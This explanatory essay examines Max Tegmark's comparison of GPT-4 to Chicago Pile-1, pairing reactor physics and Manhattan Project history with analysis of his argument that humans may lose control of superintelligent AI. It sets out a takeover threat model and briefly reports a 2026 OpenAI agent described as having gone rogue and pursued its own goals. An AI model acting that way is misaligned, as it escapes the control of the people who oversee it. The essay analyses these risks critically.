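# Max Tegmark's comparison of GPT-4 to Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor

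## What Fermi's reactor was and what it showed

On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, compares AI models that can pass for human in conversation, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to that reactor. In Sana Labs' interview *Max Tegmark*, he said the reactor was too small to frighten anyone but showed physicists that a bomb was only a few years off. He thinks such models are the same kind of warning about machines that humans cannot control.

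Fermi's reactor, Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1), was a pile of graphite and uranium about 20 feet high. On its first day it ran for less than half an hour and reached a power of about half a watt. How much anyone could learn about a bomb from it depends on some physics, most of which can be explained with one number.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

Atomic nuclei contain neutrons, particles with no electric charge. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus sometimes splits into two lighter ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered this splitting, called fission, in Berlin in 1938. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). That is about fifty million times the energy a carbon atom releases when it burns. Fission also releases two or three new neutrons, and if those split other nuclei, they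 start a chain reaction.

Most of the new neutrons never split another nucleus. Some leak out through the surface, and impurities absorb others. The uranium itself absorbs a large share, because natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that splits readily (*The atomic bomb*, 2026). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb a neutron without splitting.

Fermi got around this by slowing the neutrons down. A slow neutron is much more likely than a fast one to split uranium-235, and neutrons slow down by bouncing off light atoms. Fermi and his colleague Leo Szilard chose graphite, a form of carbon, as the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. They set the uranium in the graphite as separate lumps on a regular grid, so that a neutron could slow down mostly in the graphite, away from the uranium-238. The graphite had to be extremely pure. Fermi (1952)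 called finding enough pure material probably the greatest single difficulty of the whole development in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, his report on the experiment, which the government kept secret until 1951.

Whether a chain reaction continues depends on the multiplication factor, k, which Fermi called the reproduction factor. It is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, any chain dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself, and if k is above 1, it grows.

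Size affects k, because a bigger pile has less surface for its volume and so loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Fermi's team measured small test stacks and calculated what k would be in a pile of infinite size. They got 1.039 for uranium oxide in the best graphite and about 1.07 for uranium metal. That left a margin of only 4 to 7% for leakage, which is why the first reactor had to be as big as a house. Leakage took up nearly all of that margin in the finished pile, and Fermi put its k at about 1.0006 with every control strip out.

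A k of 1.0006 means that 10,000 fissions lead to 10,006 in the next generation. After n generations the reaction has grown by a factor of 1.0006 multiplied by itself n times, and it has doubled when

n = ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 0.693 / 0.0006 ≈ 1,155.

So the pile needed about 1,155 generations of neutrons to double its output.

### Why people could control it

A neutron generation in a large graphite pile typically lasts about a thousandth of a second, the time a neutron survives before a nucleus absorbs it. Based on that figure alone, the 1,155 generations CP-1 needed to double its power would have taken about 1.2 seconds. Within a minute its power would have risen by a factor of more than a million billion, too fast for anyone to control by sliding a rod in and out by hand.

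The experimenters could control the reaction because a small minority of neutrons are released late. More than 99% of the neutrons from fission are "prompt", released at the instant the nucleus splits. The remaining 0.65% or so are "delayed". The radioactive fragments of the split nucleus release them about 13 seconds later on average, according to the reactor-physics text *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion* (2012). These delayed neutrons raise the mean generation time to about 0.085 seconds (0.65% of 13 seconds), some 85 times longer than prompt neutrons alone would give. At that pace, 1,155 generations take roughly 98 seconds.

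This rough calculation is close to what the instruments recorded. Fermi reported that the intensity doubled about once a minute. He also gave a relaxation time (the time to grow by a factor of about 2.7) of about two minutes, which implies a doubling time closer to 83 seconds.

There were too few prompt neutrons to sustain the reaction alone. Without the delayed 0.65%, k would have fallen from 1.0006 to about 0.994, which is below 1, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons. This holds as long as k stays less than about 0.65% above 1. Past that point the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, a condition called prompt criticality, and growth becomes extremely fast. CP-1's k was 0.06% above 1, about a tenth of that margin.

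The pile was almost dull to operate. With one of the control strips a centimetre from the balance point, the relaxation time was about four hours. An operator held the power steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure, which affected how many neutrons the air in the pile absorbed. The team had built an automatic regulator but hardly used it.

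### The pile and the day

Tegmark places the reactor "under a football stadium", which is roughly right. It stood in a 30-by-60-foot racquets court beneath the West Stands of Stagg Field, the University of Chicago's athletic ground. According to UChicago News' *First nuclear reactor explained*, the project had planned to build it west of the city, but construction there fell behind. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, decided to go ahead on campus and, by his own account, did not tell the university's president.

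The builders stacked graphite bricks in 57 layers inside a wooden frame. Later histories usually put the number of bricks at about 45,000, while the appendix to Fermi's report gives 40,000. The appendix also lists 385.5 short tons of graphite, about 40 tons of uranium oxide and a little over 6 tons of uranium metal, in some 19,500 lumps. Pure metal was scarce, so the builders put it in the middle, where it was most effective. A square balloon from the Goodyear tyre company surrounded the pile in case the team had to pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, but they never needed it. The pile had no cooling and no radiation shield.

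The team could predict when the pile would start working. As the layers went up, they measured the neutron activity at the centre and divided the square of the pile's effective radius by it. The result would reach zero at the size where the reaction sustained itself. It was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36 and 9.5 at layer 54, and extending the curve gave zero at about layer 56. The design had allowed for a full sphere of about 75 layers. On the evening of 1 December the crew laid the 57th layer, locked the control rods in place and left the startup for the morning, when Fermi could be there.

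The rods were strips of cadmium, a metal that soaks up neutrons, and any one of them could keep the reaction from sustaining itself. One set worked automatically. An emergency rod hung on a rope, and the physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut it. Three men waited on a platform above with a cadmium solution to pour over the pile if all the rods failed. Hilberry doubted that any of this was needed, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Piglet and the Pumpkin Field* quotes him as saying, "I felt silly as hell." The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, however, quotes the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, who called the test a "gamble" with "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in a crowded city.

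George Weil, alone on the floor of the court, pulled out the last rod one step at a time while Fermi watched the counters from a balcony and made calculations on a slide rule. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies them by a fixed factor, roughly 100 at a k of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. After each step, the count therefore rose and then levelled off at a higher value, and Fermi predicted every one of these values. Late in the morning, an automatic rod dropped into the pile because someone had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

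In the middle of the afternoon, Fermi had Weil pull the rod out another foot and told Compton that this time the trace on the recorder would not level off. The trace kept climbing exponentially, which showed that k was above 1.

Accounts differ on how long the run lasted and how it ended. The usual account is that it lasted 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53 p.m. But a footnote in the U.S. Department of Energy pamphlet gives 3:36 as the accepted time for Weil's last pull of the control rod, so if the end time is right, the run lasted 17 minutes. According to the pamphlet, Fermi called for the emergency rod to go in, but he wrote in his own report that the automatic safety device stopped the reaction. The accounts agree that the power was about half a watt. Ten days later the team took the pile up to about 200 watts. They went no higher because the pile had no shield, and the radiation outside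 the building would have exceeded the tolerance dose.

### What the pile was for

CP-1 was a step toward producing plutonium, a new element that physicists expected to split as readily as uranium-235. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium in two further steps, which made uranium-238 useful. Uranium-235 is very hard to extract from natural uranium because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically the same, but plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it out. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the main job of Compton's laboratory was to find a workable way to produce plutonium, with the pile as proof and model for large-scale production. Arrangements for the full-size reactors were already under way in December 1942, and Fermi wanted the pile to settle open questions about their design.

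Chicago Pile-1 showed that a chain reaction in natural uranium and graphite would sustain itself, that people could hold it steady, and that the small test stacks had predicted k well. If anything, the predictions were slightly low, since Fermi judged that the true values were 0.003 or 0.004 higher.

The pile could not have produced a useful amount of plutonium. A reactor of this kind makes very roughly one gram for each megawatt-day of heat, so at half a watt, a gram would have taken more than 5,000 years.

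CP-1 differed from a bomb in both speed and material. In a 1952 newspaper article that the pamphlet reprints, Fermi called the basic process similar and attributed the difference to speed. He had designed the pile to go slowly, while a bomb has to go as fast as possible. The speed of the reaction depends on the material. A bomb uses concentrated fissile material, meaning plutonium or uranium with most of the uranium-238 removed, and no moderator. Its neutrons stay fast, and a generation lasts around ten billionths of a second. If each fission causes two more, about eighty generations can split a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. CP-1 needed 1,155 generations, and a minute or more, to double its reaction rate.

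Pulling the rods out further would not have closed that gap. Natural uranium can't sustain a chain reaction on fast neutrons, because the uranium-238 absorbs too many of them. It needs a moderator to slow the neutrons down, and that takes time. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book against building superhuman AI, says that a reactor pushed 0.65% past the self-sustaining point "explodes". That word is loose for CP-1. As the same page also describes, a runaway could have melted the uranium, set the graphite on fire and spread radioactive material over part of Chicago. But the pile would have wrecked itself long before it could release energy on the scale of a bomb.

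The experiment in the racquets court therefore could not test the fast reaction. A weapon has to run on prompt neutrons alone, and according to *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of the early test devices, physicists did not have enough enriched material to test how such a reaction behaves until early 1945.

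## Tegmark's case that GPT-4 is the same kind of warning

Tegmark gave his fullest version of the comparison near the end of his interview on Sana Labs' podcast Strange Loop, in the episode *What we can't ignore in the AI revolution*. The host, Joel Hellermark, asked which invention was most like AI, and Tegmark chose Fermi's reactor. He said physicists "totally freaked out" when they heard about it because it implied a bomb, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki followed three years later.

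Tegmark then said that the British mathematician Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would one day become as smart as people and very soon afterwards much smarter, and that people would then lose control of them by default. He said Turing also offered the Turing test as a "canary in the coal mine" to show when this was close. A machine passes the test if it can be mistaken for a human in written conversation. Tegmark called passing it "the Enrico Fermi moment when you might have a few years."

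The last step in Tegmark's argument concerned GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. He said that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, had argued that it passes the test. Tegmark added that people could squabble over whether it had passed already or would pass the next year, but "we're roughly there".

### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

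1. The first reactor was harmless, but it showed physicists that a bomb was only a few years away.
2. Once machines are as intelligent as people, they will soon be far more intelligent, and by default people will lose control of them.
3. When machines can pass for human in conversation, that point may be only a few years away.
4. GPT-4 can pass for human in conversation, or very nearly.
5. So AI that people cannot control may be only a few years away, and people should prepare for it now.

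The reactor is a precedent that shows something harmless can be good evidence that something dangerous is near. That is a fair reply to anyone who tries a chatbot, finds nothing frightening in it and concludes that there is nothing to worry about. But the reactor is not evidence about AI, and the conclusion would follow from the three claims about machines without it. The argument still depends mostly on the claim that conversation is a sign of what comes next.

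In spring 2023 Tegmark explained to The Lever, an investigative news outlet, why machines would improve so quickly after reaching human level. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all mental tasks as well as humans, could by definition do the job of developing AI. A company like Google could then replace its thousands of AI developers with machines that work around the clock, think much faster and can be copied by the million. Each round of improvement takes human developers years, but might take these machines months or weeks, and eventually minutes. The result would be superintelligence, AI as far above people in intelligence as people are above squirrels.

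On Strange Loop, Tegmark described AI self-improvement as more gradual. He said AI already speeds up its own development because programmers use it to write code faster, and that the number of people needed for this work will shrink gradually, as it did in farming. He called it a mistake to imagine that AI does not improve itself today and suddenly will tomorrow. People would notice the change coming, he said. A gradual change fits the idea of a warning sign better than a sudden jump does.

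To explain why people would lose control, Tegmark compared them to animals living where someone wants to build a hydroelectric dam. The builders don't hate the animals, but they have another goal and get their way because they are smarter.

In a September 2023 interview with Semafor, Tegmark explained why he treats conversation as the sign. *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) quotes him as saying that learning human language and common knowledge "might have been the biggest stumbling blocks holding us back." This makes the parallel with the reactor much closer, because when the Guardian printed the comparison in May 2024, Tegmark said the reactor had alarmed physicists by removing the biggest remaining hurdle to a bomb. On this reading, GPT-4 matters because of the obstacle it removed, regardless of the model's own abilities.

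Two other similarities between GPT-4 and the pile support Tegmark's argument. He agrees that GPT-4 was fairly harmless in itself, and told The Lever that it was an "oracle", a system that answers questions and cannot directly do things in the world. He also does not expect the dangerous machine to be a bigger GPT-4, just as the bomb was not a bigger pile. He said on Strange Loop that transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, will be remembered as "the vacuum tubes of AI", meaning an early technology that engineers soon replaced with a better one.

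That second likeness makes the date harder to predict, though. If a better design has to come first, the date depends partly on when someone finds it, and GPT-4's skill at conversation is little evidence of when that will be. When Hellermark asked what the models still lacked for better reasoning, Tegmark said he didn't know and that nobody knew exactly. His candidates included letting a model use other software as tools or go through several thoughts before it produces the next word, and he expected huge improvements within a year or two.

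### What Turing wrote

Turing proposed the test in a 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes.

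The 1950 paper has no warning about losing control. Turing did consider the objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He thought this too weak to need refuting and suggested that people who felt that way needed consolation.

Turing gave the warning the next year in a lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. iiab.live's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes him assuming "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines could be built. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. So Tegmark is right about what Turing expected, including that the step from thinking machines to superior ones would be short.

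Turing came closest to connecting the test with the danger in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. He also called the danger that machines might become more intelligent than people "remote" but "not astronomically remote". If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article on exaggerated fears of AI, quotes these phrases together with the line about machines taking control, as if Turing had said it all on one occasion, but that line comes from the lecture, not the radio talk.

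Tegmark added the idea that the test is a canary; Turing did not present it as an alarm in the paper, the lecture or the radio talk. In the radio talk, Turing estimated that convincing conversation was about fifty years away and that machines surpassing people could take up to a thousand years. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that once machines can converse convincingly, they are only a few years from surpassing people.

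Still, one can build something like Tegmark's canary from Turing's own statements. In the paper, Turing let success in the game stand in for thinking, and in the lecture he said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon surpass people. Together, these statements imply that a machine that does well in the game will soon have successors that people cannot control. Turing never combined them, and he didn't specify how soon machines would surpass people. The inference also works only if doing well in the game shows the kind of thinking he meant in the lecture, which lets machines go on improving.

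### What Bengio said about GPT-4

Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, did say what Tegmark attributes to him. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) ran in May, he said the latest language models already passed the Turing test and called this "a milestone that can have drastic consequences if we're not careful."

Bengio described different consequences from Tegmark's. His main concern was that people would use the models to destabilise democracies, spread disinformation and carry out cyberattacks, since it is hard to tell that one is talking to a machine. He signed the open letter of March 2023, which Tegmark's institute organised and which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Explaining his decision in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that the letter did not claim that GPT-4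 would become autonomous, and that such a claim would be "technically wrong". He thought it much more likely that people would do harm with such tools, through bad intentions or ignorance, but added that there was no guarantee against someone building dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future.

Bengio's view is therefore good support for the claim that GPT-4 passes the test, but weaker support for the claim that passing it means a loss of control is near. Even on the first claim he offers only an expert's judgement, since he cited no experiment in either place. He did come to think that human-level AI was closer than he had believed. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that recent advances had led many top researchers to revise their estimates, including himself and his fellow 2018 Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They had previously thought such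 AI was decades or even centuries away (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). But he credited progress in deep learning as a whole, and the Turing test was only one sign of that progress.

### When Tegmark has used the comparison

Sana gives no date for its interview, but Tegmark almost certainly recorded it in spring 2024. He mentions the recent death of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which was in March 2024. He also says that a paper on Quiet-STaR, a method for training language models to reason before each word, "just came out". That paper appeared the same month. The Guardian article followed in May.

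In the two 2023 interviews, with The Lever and Semafor, Tegmark made most of the argument without the reactor comparison. He told both that GPT-4 had mastered language decades before most experts expected and that Turing had warned about machines. With Semafor, he used nuclear comparisons for other purposes. He said governments limit access to plutonium and enriched uranium, and could similarly limit access to the huge collections of chips that train AI. He also compared smaller, more efficient models to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase.

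Tegmark said at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon in November 2024 that AI had arguably already passed the Turing test, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He returned to Fermi on the podcast Theories of Everything, in an episode that Podcast Notes' *Physics Absorbed Artificial Intelligence & (Maybe) Consciousness* (2025) lists under 9 September 2025. According to Video Highlight's summary of the conversation, *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*, he again called the test Turing's canary and likened it to the first nuclear chain reaction. He also said that the remaining progress would be largely a matter of engineering, which fits his view that the biggest obstacle is gone.

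Speaking to Democracy Now! in the summer of 2026, Tegmark used the canary phrase for an OpenAI agent that had gone rogue. He said the concern was now about systems that have their own goals and can actively pursue them in the world. A rogue agent is a more direct sign than GPT-4's conversation because it is already a small case of what he is warning about. GPT-4 was a warning by inference, since he said in 2023 that it could only answer questions.

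### What he wants from it, and how sure he is

Tegmark told Semafor that people didn't use to worry about Turing's warning because they thought they had decades to deal with it. He argues that if GPT-4 is like Fermi's reactor, they may have only a few years, and they have to start preparing before anyone builds the dangerous system.

The preparations he wants are mainly safety standards like those for medicines. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until it has run clinical trials and shown regulators that the benefits outweigh the risks. Tegmark wants the same for AI, with the burden of proof on the companies, first within countries and then internationally. He said on Strange Loop that about 99% of what excites people about AI has nothing to do with machines that nobody knows how to control, so he thinks the standards would slow down only the remaining 1%. According to PC Gamer, he also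 called in 2025 for developers to calculate the risk of losing control, as Compton's team had calculated the risks of the Trinity test, the first explosion of a nuclear bomb.

Tegmark is less certain about dates than the comparison might suggest. In spring 2023 he complained to The Lever that journalists dismissed superintelligence as a long-term problem, and asked what was so long-term about "two years from now". That September he told Semafor that the latest forecast for AGI was 2026, and cited a prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that superintelligence would follow within a year. When Albergotti asked whether he believed it would happen that fast, Tegmark said he was "very humble" and didn't know, though he thought it quite likely that AGI was very close.

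He used the same words two years later. In *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, an October 2025 interview with The World, he said he was "very humble" about the timing and that others expected it to take two, five or ten years. He added that superintelligence did not exist yet and that AI was still well below human level at some tasks. The two years he had mentioned in 2023 had passed by then. That doesn't refute the claim that "you might have a few years", which is too loose for any single date to refute easily.

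Tegmark's argument for precaution doesn't depend on knowing when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. In January 2015 he brought together AI developers and people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. He recalled on Strange Loop that they disagreed about how long such AI would take and whether it would turn out well, but nearly all agreed that it might come soon. He compared those who thought extinction very unlikely to homeowners who buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. On that reasoning, even sceptics should want to spend a substantial amount on making AI safe.

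The insurance argument requires only that the risk be real, so Tegmark could have made it just as well before GPT-4. The reactor comparison adds the claim that time is short. If passing the Turing test turns out to be a poor sign of what comes next, people would still have a reason to take precautions, but they would need other evidence that they have to hurry.

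## Whether the reactor showed in 1942 that a bomb was near

Tegmark claims that physicists panicked in 1942 when they heard about the reactor, that it removed the biggest remaining hurdle to a bomb, and that it meant a bomb was only a few years away. The third claim is true of the United States, which carried out the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, 957 days after CP-1 first ran. The other two are weaker. Hardly any physicists outside the project heard about the reactor before Hiroshima, and the US government had committed to building a bomb before Fermi's team finished the reactor.

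### How physicists reacted

Szilard's reaction is the best evidence for panic. The American Institute of Physics has published his recollection that, once the crowd had left, he shook Fermi's hand and told him the day would go down "as a black day in the history of mankind." But he said he already knew of the danger from *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel about a war fought with atomic bombs. He also believed Germany would force the United States to surrender if Germany alone had the bomb, so he felt he had to help build one.

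The others in the racquets court celebrated quietly. Eugene Wigner, who led the group designing the plutonium reactors, brought out a bottle of Chianti he had been hiding behind his back, and they drank it from paper cups. According to the U.S. Department of Energy pamphlet, they drank to success and to the hope that they were the first to achieve it. Most of them feared a German bomb. According to the pamphlet's epilogue, Wigner had bought the wine a year earlier, and the final success was almost anticlimactic.

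Compton telephoned James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the officials overseeing the project, and the two improvised a code. "The Italian navigator has landed in the New World," Compton said. Conant asked how the natives were, and Compton replied, "Very friendly." Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the reply as "Everyone landed safe and happy." Compton had reason to pass on the good news quickly because Conant doubted that the pile was the best route to a bomb and preferred enriching uranium, which means concentrating the uranium-235 in it.

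Almost nobody else knew about the reactor. Fermi's wife, Laura, gave a party that evening, and guests kept congratulating her husband. When she asked why, the physicist Leona Woods told her that he had sunk a Japanese admiral. Laura Fermi learned the truth in August 1945, when her husband brought home an advance copy of the government's account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Most of the world's physicists also found out around then, too late to take the reactor as a warning, because the bomb had already destroyed two cities.

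Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research and chaired the committee in charge of the bomb, did draw a warning from the reactor. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), he pointed out that any power station built on the same principle would also produce a material that was very probably a "super explosive". He thought this raised questions "of the greatest gravity" about control and post-war international relations. This is close to Tegmark's worry, although Bush was thinking about the decades after the war and still wanted the bomb as soon as possible.

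The alarm that Tegmark describes fits 1939 much better than 1942. Soon after the discovery of fission, Fermi, Szilard and two colleagues privately agreed to delay publishing their findings for fear of helping the Nazis. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had drafted to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. If the physicists' alarm was the warning sign, it came about six years before the first bomb.

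### What the government had already decided

Much of the history supports Tegmark's claim about the hurdle. Making plutonium in quantity required a working reactor, and for a long time nobody knew whether natural uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's first two large test stacks, at Columbia University in New York, gave values of k of only 0.87 and 0.918. German physicists tested graphite that contained too many impurities and gave up on it. Two of the three bombs that exploded in 1945, those at Trinity and Nagasaki, used plutonium from reactors descended from Fermi's pile.

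But Fermi's team had mostly cleared this hurdle before December. By July 1942 the small test stacks had given results good enough for the team to choose a design for the full pile, and the government did not wait for it to run before making its big decisions:

- **October 1941:** Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research and development, but not to start production without further permission, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.
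- **January 1942:** Roosevelt returned Bush's next report with a handwritten "OK" and advised him to keep it in his own safe. In March, Roosevelt (1942), in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, wrote that time was "very much of the essence."
- **June 1942:** Compton's laboratory began designing a full-scale plutonium reactor, according to the Department of Energy's *The Plutonium Path to the Bomb*.
- **August and September 1942:** The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name, and put Leslie Groves in charge. He soon chose a site in Tennessee, Oak Ridge, for production plants (Department of Energy).
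- **November 1942:** The project's leaders decided to skip pilot plants and go straight to industrial production. On 25 November, Groves picked Los Alamos in New Mexico for the laboratory that would design the bomb (Atomic Archive).
- **1 December 1942:** Groves wrote to the chemical company DuPont, authorising it to design and build the plutonium plant. The pile ran for the first time the next day.

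Groves had also appointed a committee in November, under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis, to compare the possible routes to a bomb. It visited Chicago on Thanksgiving, before the pile was finished, and then went to Berkeley. By the time the members returned to Chicago, they had drafted a report that recommended going ahead with full-size piles, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 electromagnetic separation process wins approval*. One member, Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, then watched Fermi start the reactor while the others met about a different type of pile.

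The same account calls the chain reaction "a foregone conclusion". That partly reflects hindsight, since Conant was still sceptical about the pile and the Lewis committee mentioned the "many uncertainties" of the process. But for people who had seen the measurements from the test stacks, CP-1 mostly confirmed what they already expected. Outsiders would have learned much more from the reactor, but the project kept it secret from them.

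Historians differ somewhat on how much CP-1 mattered to the bomb project. According to the U.S. Department of Energy pamphlet, it was not "especially decisive" in pushing the project forward, but it played an important part in Roosevelt's approval of an all-out effort on 28 December. Atomic Archive treats that approval as "inevitable" after the decisions of the previous three years. The reactor probably made the plutonium plant easier to approve, but it did not persuade the leaders to rely on plutonium. On 10 December, the Military Policy Committee (1942) decided both to carry the Chicago method forward "full blast" and to build two kinds of uranium enrichment plant.

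### What was still to be done

The largest remaining job was to produce enough fissile material. CP-1 cost an estimated $2.7 million, and the whole project cost about $2 billion. About 60% of that went to Oak Ridge, mostly to enrich uranium, and another 20% to the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. In December 1942, then, most of the spending and labour was still to come.

Enriching uranium did not depend on reactors. The Lewis committee judged that gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, had the best overall chance of success. Y-12, an electromagnetic enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, began operating in November 1943 and employed 22,400 people at its peak. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium from Oak Ridge, so the Manhattan Project could have built it even if CP-1 had failed. Tegmark goes from the reactor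 to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but only the Nagasaki bomb grew out of the reactor work.

The plutonium route also had other hurdles, some of which were discovered only in 1944. The War Department approved buying the land at Hanford in February 1943, and the first reactor there started up in September 1944. Its design power was 250 megawatts, about 500 million times what CP-1 produced on its first day. It soon lost power and shut down because one of the products of fission was absorbing neutrons. CP-1 had run at far too low a power for this problem to appear. The engineers got the Hanford reactor working by loading more uranium into spare channels that DuPont had added as a precaution.

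Tests a few months earlier had revealed a worse problem. The first plutonium from a larger experimental reactor would not work in the type of bomb Los Alamos had planned. In July 1944, 19 months after CP-1, the laboratory abandoned that design and reorganised itself around a much more difficult one. The Trinity test was necessary because nobody could be sure the new design would work. If the design had failed, the United States would have had reactors and plutonium but no plutonium bomb.

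CP-1 therefore removed one large obstacle on one of the two routes to a bomb. It is hard to call that obstacle the biggest, because the project nearly failed over the new bomb design a year and a half later.

### When people expected a bomb

The claim that a bomb was a few years away has strong support from the time. Two weeks after the reactor ran, Bush's report gave the government a set of dated odds. It offered:

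- an "extremely small" chance that bomb production could begin before 1 June 1944
- a "somewhat better" chance before 1 January 1945
- a "good chance" before or during the first half of 1945.

Bush put no numbers on these chances, which were for making bombs "at the desired rate", about one a month, rather than for making a single bomb. He also assumed that the project would get the highest priority for materials and workers. Without that priority, he considered the date "absolutely impossible to predict".

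This was a good forecast. The Trinity test came 16 days after the end of the first half of 1945, and the Army Air Forces dropped two more bombs in the next four weeks. Anyone who read the report in December 1942 would have expected a bomb in about two and a half years, as Tegmark says.

However, Bush did not base these odds on the reactor. He mentioned it briefly in his list of progress and discussed it at length only in a section on generating power, where he gave the wrong date for it. His schedule depended on how fast the project could build its plants. He also thought there was still a chance that plutonium would not explode, and that nobody could be sure without about half a kilogram of it.

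People were predicting a bomb within a few years well before the reactor was built. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, estimated that a bomb would take about two years, which was about two years too short. According to Atomic Archive, the committee dismissed the idea of producing plutonium. Soon after taking charge of the plutonium work in December 1941, when no reactor existed, Compton proposed a schedule with a chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb two years later, by January 1945. The chain reaction came a month early and the bomb about six months late.

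Forecasts of when a bomb would be ready moved later after the reactor ran, which suggests that the reactor was not the decisive sign. In June 1942 Bush and Conant had expected a bomb by early 1944, but in December the best estimate was around the end of 1944 or the start of 1945. The date moved mainly because scientists had raised their estimate of how much fissile material each bomb would need, so the plants had to be larger. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist behind the electromagnetic method, was more hopeful and thought his machines could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb by July 1944, a year before the project had one ready.

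### How long other countries took

Tegmark uses only the American case. The table shows the time from first reactor to first nuclear explosion for the United States and six other countries.

| Country | First reactor | First nuclear explosion | Lag | Material in the first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CP-1, December 1942 | July 1945 | 2.6 years | Plutonium |
| Soviet Union | F-1, December 1946 | August 1949 | 2.7 years | Plutonium |
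| Britain | GLEEP, August 1947 | October 1952 | 5.1 years | Plutonium |
| China | Soviet-supplied research reactor, June 1958 | October 1964 | 6.3 years | Enriched uranium |
| France | ZOÉ, December 1948 | February 1960 | 11.2 years | Plutonium |
| India | Apsara, August 1956 | May 1974 | 17.8 years | Plutonium |
| Canada | ZEEP, September 1945 | None | No bomb after 81 years | None |

The United States and the Soviet Union had the shortest lags between reactor and bomb, and both ran crash programmes. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet reactor, like Fermi's, was a step in a bomb project already under way. The lags were short partly because the same people were working on the reactor and the bomb at once, with almost unlimited government support.

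Knowing how to build a bomb helped other countries less than one might expect. Soviet scientists could read Smyth's official account, and spies at Los Alamos had given them a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, which they largely copied. They still took three weeks longer than the Americans to get from their first reactor to their first bomb. But the war had devastated their country and they began with very little uranium, so without the spies they might have taken much longer. Britain took almost twice as long as the United States, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, because it had far less money and industry to spare.

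The longer lags between a first reactor and a first bomb have more to do with politics. France built its first reactor in 1948, but its government did not begin to work towards a weapon until late 1954, and then took about five years to produce one. India built its first research reactor without having decided to build a bomb. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a later reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

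For the first four countries to build a bomb, the date of the political decision is a better guide to when the first bomb came than the date of the first reactor. The United States took three and a half years from Roosevelt's "OK" in January 1942, and the Soviet Union took four from Stalin's order. Britain took nearly six from its decision in January 1947, and France took about five. The range is roughly three and a half to six years from the decision, compared with 2.6 to 11.2 years from the reactor. China fits less well, since it took almost ten years from its decision in January 1955 and lost Soviet help along the way. Its first bomb also used enriched uranium, so it did not depend directly on the country's first reactor.

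A physicist who knew only about the reactor in December 1942 would have known that plutonium could be made, but could not have estimated when a bomb would be ready without knowing whether a government was paying for the factories. If the physicist also knew about the programme behind the reactor, they would have been right to expect a bomb within a few years.

Canada had what it needed to build a bomb, but its government never decided to build one. The country had taken part in the wartime work, started the first reactor outside the United States, and had uranium ore that Bush's report described as the best supply available. Most countries with reactors have also chosen not to build a bomb. About thirty now run nuclear power stations, and only nine have nuclear weapons. Every other country in the table is there because it built a bomb, so the table makes it look as if reactors lead to bombs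 much more regularly than they have.

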